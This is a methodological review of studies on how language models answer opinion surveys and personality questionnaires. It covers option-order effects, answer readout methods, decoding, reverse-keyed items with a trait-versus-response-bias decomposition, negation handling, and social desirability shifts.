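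Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Every model seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. If training data decided whose opinions a model reflects, models with different training should favour different groups. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that base models were most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic people, and that they reflected widowed people and people over 65 poorly. In those polls, the groups that base models matched best had the most evenly spread answers within their categories (income, ideology and religion), while widowed people and people over 65 had the least evenly spread answers within theirs.

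The problem persists in newer models. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) asked OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to state what percentage of people would choose each answer to World Values Survey questions. Among 66 countries and regions, Mongolia's answers were the second closest to the model's figures, because they are spread almost evenly across the options.

Some models have the opposite problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people worst on the questions that divided them most, according to *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025). Evenly spread answers would have matched best on those questions, so the model's answers were probably too concentrated. Such a model will resemble any group whose members mostly choose the model's most frequent answer. In both cases, before claiming that a model represents a group, researchers should check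 that its answers are at least closer to the group's than to an even spread.

### World Values Survey questions with eleven changes

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested nine chat models from 2024 on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model every question in its original form and in 11 altered forms, 25 times per form, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Five of the changes affected the answer options or what followed them, for example by reversing the order or removing "Don't know". Another five affected the question, through typing errors, synonyms or paraphrase. The last combined a paraphrase with reversed options. The prompt required the models to answer, because they rarely gave a usable answer without that instruction.

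The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution after the change as before it.

| Model | Options reversed | Question paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 53 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 61 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 53 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a strict test, since one different answer in 25 counts as a failure. A model that varies its answers anyway will fail by chance, which partly explains the zeros for the smallest model. Larger models were generally steadier, though Mistral 7B did about as well as models many times its size. Gemini's fall to 24% shows that testing one change at a time can make a model look more robust than it is. Nearly all the models were also less stable on longer scales.

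All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was 5% for Llama 3.2 1B, 27% for Gemini, 118% for Llama 3.3 70B and over 2,000% for Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely chose the option when it came first. Rupprecht and colleagues call this a recency bias. But the numbers in front of the options stayed in ascending order, so an option that moved from first to last also went from the lowest number to the highest. A tendency to choose high numbers would give the same result. The census study found the opposite tendency, towards A, but it labelled the options with letters instead of numbers and measured probabilities instead of written replies.

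### Reading the answer from probabilities or from text

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to read a model's answer, using 206 World Values Survey questions and open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The first uses the probability of the option's label, such as "A". The second uses the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". In the third, the model writes ten replies, and the researchers count how often it chooses each option. They also varied the style of the prompt, reversed the labels, and replaced letters with numbers.

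No method was fully stable, but scoring the whole answer was the most stable on average. In the Llama and Qwen models, written replies changed less than label probabilities when the options were altered, but neither method was consistently more stable when the prompt style changed. These results support written replies less strongly than those of Ahnert and colleagues, who found written text far more stable than first-token probabilities when models predicted particular people's answers. Models that were sensitive to the options also tended to be sensitive to the prompt, so much of the instability remains after averaging over several prompts in a single option order.

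Label probabilities also depend on which token is counted. Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some put most of their probability on the version with the space. Counting the wrong version could change more than half of a model's answers.

Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but worthless, so they also checked whether naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards those of its people. Label probabilities usually moved the most, while written answers hardly moved in some models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers who study commercial models often have to use written answers anyway, because few providers release the full probabilities.

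### Decoding and the self-correlation distance

Even among written answers, the result depends on how the model generates them. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models either stated a number directly or justified it first, and either took the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or sampled at random.

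When answers are scaled from 0 to 1, the average squared difference between countries ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When Mistral's model justified its answers, its difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. Sampling therefore put the model about as close to Americans as another Western country is, while greedy decoding put it much further from them than Iranians are from Germans. A stable estimate required about 100 samples, and most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

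Averages also ignore how answers go together. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's *self-correlation distance* measures whether a model's answers have the same links. Let $R^{\text{human}}_{ij}$ be the correlation between the answers to questions $i$ and $j$ across people, and $R^{\text{model}}_{ij}$ the same correlation across repeated runs of the model. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two tables of correlations:

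$$d = \lVert R^{\text{model}} - R^{\text{human}} \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(R^{\text{model}}_{ij} - R^{\text{human}}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

A model that answered at random could match an evenly divided population on every question, but its answers would be uncorrelated, which the distance between correlation tables would show. The published values look rescaled, because the raw norm of a correlation table for 143 questions is at least 12 and the paper gives about 1.7 for people, but they can still be compared with each other. Distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, and distances between models and people from about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral's model, with justification and sampling, had the best averages but a distance of 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated, as if each run followed a simple ideology.

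Libovický asked all the questions in one conversation, so another possible explanation is that a run that began with high numbers kept producing them. Asking each question in a new conversation and reversing the scales would help to show whether the answers reflect rigid values or a habit of repeating similar numbers.

### Whether people do the same

The order of options affects people's answers too. People tend to favour early options when they read a questionnaire and late ones when an interviewer reads it aloud. If order affected models' answers in the same way, researchers could perhaps use models to find faults in a survey before giving it to people.

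Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, compared models' response biases with people's, using 2,578 pairs of questions based on American opinion polls. Some pairs differed in ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or inviting agreement. Others differed only by typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers. None of the nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, reproduced the human pattern across all five biases, and every one changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of the errors. Chat training made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to the errors. People are easier to sway when they are unsure of their opinion, but the models showed no consistent link between uncertainty and how easily their answers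 changed.

The term "human-like" in the title of Rupprecht and colleagues' paper needs qualifying. The models preferred the last option, which is typical of people who hear the questions, but the models read them. The size of the effect also differs. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of models built on Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas order effects in human surveys are generally modest. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people and models on scenarios about a man and a woman in the same profession. Whether the man or the woman came first had no significant effect on people, but it had large effects on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that varied by profession.

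### Newer models

The effect is much smaller in the largest models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to exam questions from A through to D and measured how much accuracy changed. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the best and worst positions reached 57 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, it was between 2 and 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, but rose to 21 points in Chinese. Asking a model to think step by step usually reduced the gap, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no gap when it reasoned at length before answering.

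Questions with correct answers provide limited evidence about surveys. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who attribute position bias to cases in which a model is uncertain which of its top choices to select. The position of an option has little effect when a model can identify the capital of France, but it may be all that determines the answer to a question about values.

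Recent tests using questions with no correct answer have mostly found small effects from option order. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose 29,580 times among five responses to a crisis, listed in random order. An unbiased model would pick each position 20% of the time, and Claude's shares ran from 18.8% to 22.1%, a statistically significant but small bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found mostly small effects in recent models, except in GPT-5 mini. It favoured the first-listed option by 16 points when it restated its view in its own words, and the last-listed one by 23 points when it had to say yes or no. Testing for order bias in one answer format therefore doesn't establish how a model will behave in another.

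### What counterbalancing repairs

Counterbalancing is still the best general remedy, and for commercial models that return only text it is often the only one. It is also a better use of money than repeating a question in the same order, which can't reveal a position bias because the bias repeats too. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 60.9% of the time when the budget went on repeated samples, and 62.5% when part of it went on reordering the options. Rotating the options so that each appears once in every position takes $k$ prompts for $k$ options, while covering every possible order takes $k!$, or 120 for a five-point scale.

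Reversing a scale takes little computation, but it leaves the middle option in the middle, so it can't show whether a model chooses "neither agree nor disagree" because of its content or its position.

Averaging over answer orders also doesn't recover the preference a model would have shown without the bias. Suppose a model would choose "yes" 70% of the time without the bias (odds of 7 to 3), and that coming first multiplies an option's odds by 20. The model then chooses "yes" 98% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second. The average is 54%, so a clear preference looks like indifference. If the bias does multiply the odds, taking the geometric mean of the two odds instead of averaging the percentages recovers the 70%. A strong A-bias could therefore have hidden real preferences in the census result. In the paper's own example about giving birth, however, the correction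 only raises "yes" from 52% to 54%, so that model had almost no preference on that question.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. The Korean model declined to answer 92.6% of the time when the "unknown" option came first and about 95% of the time when it came second or third. Scoring every question in one fixed rotation misstated the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between an answer and "unknown" solely because of position. Researchers who want to quote a model's answer to a particular question therefore have to look at each order separately.

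Comparisons between models may be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two defensible courses of action. Changes in role, topic, language and temperature shifted scores by more than 20% of the scale but largely preserved the models' rank order.

Reordering the answer options doesn't correct a tendency to agree or a bias towards the word "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, can still lean heavily towards one of these words, depending on the model.

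## Reversed items in personality and risk questionnaires given to 56 models

Reordering the options can't expose a habit of agreeing with everything. For that, a researcher has to reverse the statements themselves.

In an early study, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models whether they agreed, yes or no, with 693 statements from 39 instruments. They also wrote two opposites of every statement. One adds a negation, so that "Poor people often lack a competitive drive to get ahead" becomes "Poor people do not lack a competitive drive to get ahead". The other reverses the meaning without a negating word, as in "Poor people have a competitive drive to get ahead".

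Each model's score was the share of statements on which its answer flipped when the statement was reversed. A model that always says yes scores 0, one that answers at random scores about 0.5, and one that answers by content should score close to 1. Ten of the 15 models scored near 0.5 or below. All 15 did worse when the reversed statement had no negating word. Most looked much more consistent when the researchers only swapped "Yes or No" for "No or Yes". Telling a model "You are a normal person" made its answers to the reversed statements less consistent on average.

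Only Flan-T5-XL (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored above 0.6 on both kinds of reversal and on two checks of the answer options. The researchers picked that threshold by inspection, and all three models are now outdated. Checking whether an answer flips also doesn't show how much of the answer comes from content and how much from habit. In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues worked out a way to separate the two and applied it to 56 models.

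### Separating the trait from the bias

Their starting point is an equation for a single answer, in which respondent $i$ responds to item $j$:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ is positive if the respondent leans towards "agree" and negative if they lean towards "disagree".

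For example, a fairly neurotic respondent might have a trait level of 4 on a 1-to-5 scale and no bias. The equation gives an answer of 3 + 1 = 4 to "I worry about things" and 3 − 1 = 2 to "I keep my cool". A bias of 0.5 raises both answers, to 4.5 and 2.5, whereas a higher trait level raises the first and lowers the second.

Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves a mean for the forward items and a mean for the reverse-keyed ones (before recoding):

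$$\bar R_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad \bar R_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Rearranging gives an estimate of each:

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r) \qquad\qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.2, so the trait estimate is 3.2, barely above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint, so the bias is 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2 and call the model neurotic, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would recode 3.8 as 2.2 and call it calm.

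More generally, if a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score comes out as

$$\theta + (1-2p)\,b$$

With a fifth of the items reversed, the model in the example scores 3.8. The bias cancels out only when half are reversed, which lowers the score to 3.2. Whoever selects the items can therefore shift the model's personality score within a range of $2b$, which is two points here.

The difference between forward and reverse-keyed means measures agree bias only if the reverse-keyed answers are recoded first; on raw answers, it measures the trait instead. Sühr and colleagues (2023) did recode them, and for a single trait their agree bias equals $2b$. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrects a published index that was calculated from raw answers and so rose when answers followed the content of the items. Correcting the index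 and the scoring of reverse-keyed items cut the apparent acquiescence of GPT-5.4 mini from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.21.

The same logic shows what makes respondents differ from one another. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait across respondents and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the bias, the two means have covariance $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. Each mean on its own has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2$ once the noise has averaged out. Their correlation is therefore

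$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

and solving for the share of the variance that comes from bias gives

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The correlation is −1 and the bias share is 0% if respondents differ only in the trait, while the values are +1 and 100% if they differ only in bias. This assumes that trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, that bias affects both kinds of item equally, and that both kinds measure the trait equally well. Any remaining noise moves the correlation towards 0 and the share towards 50%, which makes two groups of respondents look more alike than they are.

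### What people and models answered

Meyer and colleagues treated each of the 56 models as one respondent. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. All had been trained for chat. The models filled in the IPIP-NEO-300, which yields five personality scores, and 24 scales and tasks from the risk-preference battery of Frey and colleagues. The researchers counted each measure of a single trait as one instrument, for a total of 29. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people to the personality questionnaire and from 1,507 people to the risk battery. In the main condition, they presented each item in a fresh conversation, set the temperature to zero, and required the model to give one of the listed answers and nothing else.

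Between 40% and 60% of the items for each personality trait are reverse-keyed, so the questionnaire suits the test well. The table shows the correlation between the mean scores on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

| Trait | 56 models | Without 5 models that gave one answer throughout | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
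| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agree that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool, whereas models that agree more with one statement also tend to agree more with the other. Response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people. Excluding the five models that always gave the same number lowers the models' share to roughly 78% to 87%. For the remaining 51 models, the lowest confidence bound is a correlation of +0.32, which corresponds to a share of 66%.

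The researchers then scored each respondent twice on every instrument with enough items of both kinds, once using the forward items and once using the reverse-keyed items. The two profiles nearly matched for the average person but differed for every model, and the gap was substantial even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The average bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality instruments. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests than about risk scales, but they didn't test this.

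### Why reliability disappears when items are reversed

Most instruments researchers have borrowed for models have few or no reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues call the extent to which an instrument separates trait from bias its *response orthogonality*. They measure it by the proportion of reverse-keyed items, and it is complete when half the items are reverse-keyed.

The response equation predicts what this does to internal consistency, which they measure by the average correlation between items after recoding. Two items with the same key share both the trait and the bias. Two items with opposite keys still share the trait, but recoding turns the bias around in one of them, so that it pulls them apart. Averaged over all pairs in a long instrument, the correlation is approximately

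$$\bar r \approx \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Two hypothetical groups show the size of the effect. In the first, the trait accounts for 0.10 of the variance in answers, bias for 0.50 and noise for 0.40. In the second, the trait accounts for 0.30, bias for 0.04 and noise for 0.66.

| Proportion of items reversed | Mostly bias | Mostly trait |
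|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Without reversed items, the group that answers mostly by habit looks nearly twice as consistent as the group that answers by content.

The real data show the same pattern. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' internal consistency. Where all or nearly all items were forward-keyed, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. Alpha can fall below zero because a short balanced instrument has more pairs of items with opposite keys than with the same key. For example, two forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items make four opposite pairs and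 two matching ones.

People's answers also became less consistent as the share of reversed items rose, but the correlation was only −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on the one-sided questionnaires and clearly more consistent on the balanced ones.

The researchers questioned the open models in ten different ways, and the models' correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all of them. These included leaving earlier items visible, reading answer probabilities instead of generated text, and listing the options in the opposite order. In another condition, the model saw the answers that each of the 1,507 people had given up to that point. Flipping the options for a whole questionnaire can't solve the problem, because the bias still shifts the answers to every item in the same direction. Flipping them for half the items might solve it, but Meyer and colleagues haven't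 tried this.

In tasks that ask for a choice between gambles, the risky option likewise has to appear under each letter equally often. In one task in the battery, the risky option is in one position when the problem involves gains and in the other when it involves losses. A respondent who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as many people do, would pick the same letter throughout and look biased toward it. The self-report scales don't have this flaw, and they show the same decline in consistency.

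*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a similar collapse in alpha in newer models, but only on one trait. The 25 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with 16 reverse-keyed items. Alpha for extraversion was 0.93 on the forward items alone and 0.17 on the full scale. The full scales for the other four traits had alphas between 0.63 and 0.80, far higher than those of the balanced instruments in the 56-model study. Because fewer than half the items were reversed, bias can still account for some of this consistency.

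### Whether the models misread negation

Reverse-keyed items often contain words like "not". A model that overlooks the negation gives the same answer to a statement and its opposite, which shows up in the equations as response bias. So we can't use the decomposition alone to distinguish response bias from misreading.

Current models still make such errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. The open models repeated theirs 37% to 71% of the time, more often when they had been confident in the original answer. Because the questions are strange, a model might treat the "not" as the user's mistake, so the failure rate on ordinary survey statements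 could be much lower.

A negation can affect a model without changing its answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, had six older open models complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of cases without the negation and 45% to 58% with it. The negation moved the odds in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often not far enough, which the researchers traced to late layers that favour words commonly associated with the subject. On a Likert scale, a shift too small to cross the midpoint would appear as a weak trait combined with a strong bias.

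Two checks by Meyer and colleagues show that overlooking words like "not" can't explain the result. When they recalculated the personality correlations using only reverse-keyed items without a negating word, the figures changed by between −0.03 and +0.08. In the risk battery, only one of the 30 items in an impulsivity questionnaire contains an explicit negation, but the consistency of the answers still falls.

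Some models might still miss opposites that contain no negating word, which were harder for every model that Shu and colleagues tested. The gambling tasks are evidence against misreading as a general explanation, because they contain no statement to misread. Reversing an item there only moves the risky option to the other position, yet the models' consistency still collapses. To check for misreading in a questionnaire, a researcher could ask the model which of two opposite statements describes a more anxious person. If the model answers correctly but still agrees with both statements about itself, it has understood the items.

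### Larger models and proprietary models

Larger models show the bias too. Among the 46 open models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. When Meyer and colleagues split the models at 7.5 billion parameters, internal consistency depended on reversed items to about the same degree in both halves.

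The ten proprietary models were significantly less biased than the open ones on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was the same size as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. But their forward and reverse-keyed means were still positively correlated, whereas people's are strongly negatively correlated. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers tested them in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover models released since.

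The gap between the best models and people depends on whether the models are compared with individuals or with an average respondent. Meyer and colleagues also combined the human participants' answers into an average respondent, which had a bias of 0.09, compared with 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones. Averaging makes the comparison fairer in one way, because it removes random error from the human figure. But it also lets the biases of people who agree too readily cancel those of people who disagree too readily, so the average respondent is less biased than most individual participants.

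### A bias in both directions

Some of the 56 models leaned towards "agree" and others towards "disagree", so the tendency to agree that Sühr and colleagues found in 2023 doesn't explain the newer result. Each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction within a questionnaire, which rules out noise as the explanation, but it carried over less well from questionnaires to gambling tasks. Socially desirable responding doesn't explain the bias either, since the decomposition counts a preference for flattering answers as part of the trait.

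*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found no general tendency to agree. Braun had five models released in 2024 and early 2025 classify legal texts, for example by labeling a contract clause valid or void. Braun then rephrased the choice as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In English, GPT-4o picked the first category 2,129 times when choosing between the two names, but said yes to it only 1,249 times when asked a plain yes-or-no question. The other four models shifted the same way. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

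Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The counts for the "disagree" wording don't fit this well. With that wording, "no" means accepting the first category. GPT-4o would have said it 2,129 times if it had kept to its earlier judgments, but it said it 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than their earlier choices implied. A reluctance to endorse the first category would explain both shifts. So would a habit of choosing the category listed first in the original question, because Braun always listed the same one first and the habit would have inflated its baseline count. None of these explanations is acquiescence, but the texts were all legal and the questions had correct answers, unlike personality items.

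No one has explained where the two-sided bias comes from. Meyer and colleagues consider it a distinct phenomenon that neither chat training nor random decoding readily explains, and they suggest testing base models next.

### Items written for people

When an item such as "I like to go to parties" doesn't apply to a model, the answer may depend only on the model's preference for one end of the scale. The risk battery even includes a screening test for drug abuse. If this explanation is right, the problem is with the questionnaires, and the bias should shrink when the items describe things that models do.

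Contreras's results support this. The 240 items written for that study concern habits such as adding unrequested detail or declining borderline requests, and about half are reverse-keyed. An example is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". On the human questionnaire's extraversion scale, the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was 0.64 points. With the same models and the same five answer options, the gap was at most 0.22 points on the scales built from the new items.

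That comparison makes the new items look somewhat better than they are. Contreras kept only the 100 items whose answers grouped together well, which tends to discard items the models answered out of habit, and two of the five scales have almost no reversed items left. The scores were also nearly unrelated to human raters' judgements of the models' behaviour, so the better-fitting items reduced the bias but did not make the answers informative about much else.

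Rewriting a human questionnaire for language models may not be enough to make it valid. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) judged how well the items in five Big Five questionnaires fit what they are supposed to measure (content validity). The original items fell short for language models, while adapted ones could reach an acceptable level. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of 0.92 or more, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

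### Differences between models and the stability of one model

The 81% to 90% figure describes how models differ from one another. It doesn't measure how far any one model's answers depend on content. Suppose that three models all have a neuroticism level of exactly 4 and differ only in bias:

| Model | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse-keyed mean | Trait estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
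| Y | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Z | +0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The two means have a correlation of +1, so bias accounts for all the variance between the models. But every model rates the worried statements two points higher than the calm ones, which a habit of agreeing couldn't produce. A questionnaire would be useless for ranking these models by neuroticism, but it would measure each model's neuroticism correctly if half its items were reversed.

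Something like this could happen in practice, because AI companies train their chat models towards similar standards of helpfulness and politeness. Models would then vary little in the trait, and even a moderate bias would account for most of the variation in their scores. The 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found is what one would expect if models hardly differed in personality.

Unlike X, Y and Z, the 56 models have trait estimates that cluster around the midpoint on all five traits, which means that most models gave similar answers to the two kinds of item. Constant or random answers also produce a midpoint estimate, so a researcher has to check the bias estimate and how the answers vary from item to item before calling such a model moderate.

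In the main condition, each model answered each item once, at temperature zero. This is enough to show whether a single model answers the 30 or so forward items systematically differently from the 30 or so reverse-keyed ones, but not whether it would produce the same profile in a second run, under another prompt or in a different role. Temperature zero can also make a slight lean from 3 towards 4 look like a full-point difference.

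Contreras asked every item 30 times at temperature 1, and the extraversion gap appeared in those averages, so it isn't a by-product of always taking the most likely answer. Scores on the new scales from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the last 15. This high repeatability doesn't show that the scales measure a trait, because a response bias would be just as repeatable.

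The measured reliability also depends on whether each respondent is a model or a persona. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that when 11 models answered a Big Five questionnaire under many different personas, alpha averaged 0.79 to 0.86 across the traits, similar to values for people. The response equation shows why this needn't contradict the results from 56 models. Personas create differences in the trait, while a model's own bias is the same for all its personas and adds nothing to the variance. Alpha therefore stays high even if the bias shifts every persona's score by a full point.

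Stable differences between models do exist beyond response bias, according to Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, how concrete or how morally loaded a word is, and did so five times. The researchers split each rating as follows:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

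For word $i$, model $j$ and repetition $k$, $\tau_i$ is the models' consensus on the word, $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency to give high or low numbers, $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's own consistent deviation on that word, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is whatever changes between repetitions. Consensus accounted for 32% of the variance and the models' own deviations for 17%. The share from deviations ranged from 5% for pleasantness to 34% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations.

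Because every model rates every word several times, the design can separate a model's general tendency to rate high or low from consistent differences in how it rates particular words, and both from chance. But the equation has no separate term for a tendency to use extreme numbers. A model that uses 1 and 9 freely will rate high-rated words higher and low-rated words lower than other models do, and the equation will count some of that as individuality. A word rating is also not a personality trait, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would show up in how the models behave.

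## Personality statements paired by how desirable they sound

A respondent who always gives the most admirable answer will agree with "I am kind" and disagree with "I am unkind". Reversing the item changes the answer, as it should, so this respondent passes the test that most of the 56 models failed. Someone who really is kind would answer both items the same way, so the equations that separate trait from bias give the same result for both respondents.

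According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the psychologist Edwards introduced social desirability in 1953 as a link between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it. Later questionnaires included statements that few people could truthfully endorse, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", to detect this tendency. A person who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating. This check works less well for a chatbot, which may apologise every time a user corrects it and could accurately answer "true".

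### Scores that improve when a model sees more questions

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of the bias in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models, all now outdated, and varied how many items each prompt contained. They started a new session for each batch of items and never asked the models to make a good impression. The table shows GPT-4's scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with the change expressed in standard deviations (SDs) of human scores.

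| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the direction that people admire, by an average of 1.20 SDs. An average person who changed that much would end up around the 88th percentile. Among the other models, going from one item to ten moved Llama 3 by 0.98 SDs, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18. Larger and newer models generally shifted more.

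A growing tendency to agree can't explain this shift. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item, that tendency would have lowered openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. GPT-4's scores still moved 0.54 SDs in the desirable direction, compared with 1.15 when every item was forward-keyed. Averaging the two versions cancels any change in agreement and leaves a shift of roughly 0.85 SDs. Paraphrasing the items and shuffling their order made little difference. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for every trait, so checking internal consistency alone would not have revealed the shift.

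Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred they were taking a personality test, since telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that models pick up the behaviour from their training data and from human feedback. Salecha added that the behaviour is hard to trace to any one phase of training.

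O'Malley (2026) found a similar pattern in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. Four models from 2024 played a random member of the public and filled in questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle, with the items either in separate prompts or all together. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the items appeared together. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, GPT-4o mini averaged 17.5 with separate items and 5.6 with the full list. But its answers indicated more drinking with the full list.

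O'Malley points out that these shifts could have other explanations. A longer prompt may lead a model to write in a more clinical style, and a model that sees one item without context may choose something near the middle. The second explanation could also apply to GPT-4, since its one-item scores were all within 0.64 points of the midpoint. If so, those scores are less informative than the later ones rather than more honest. Salecha's test with a single labelled question shows that the shift doesn't require a long list, but the label could also have supplied the missing context.

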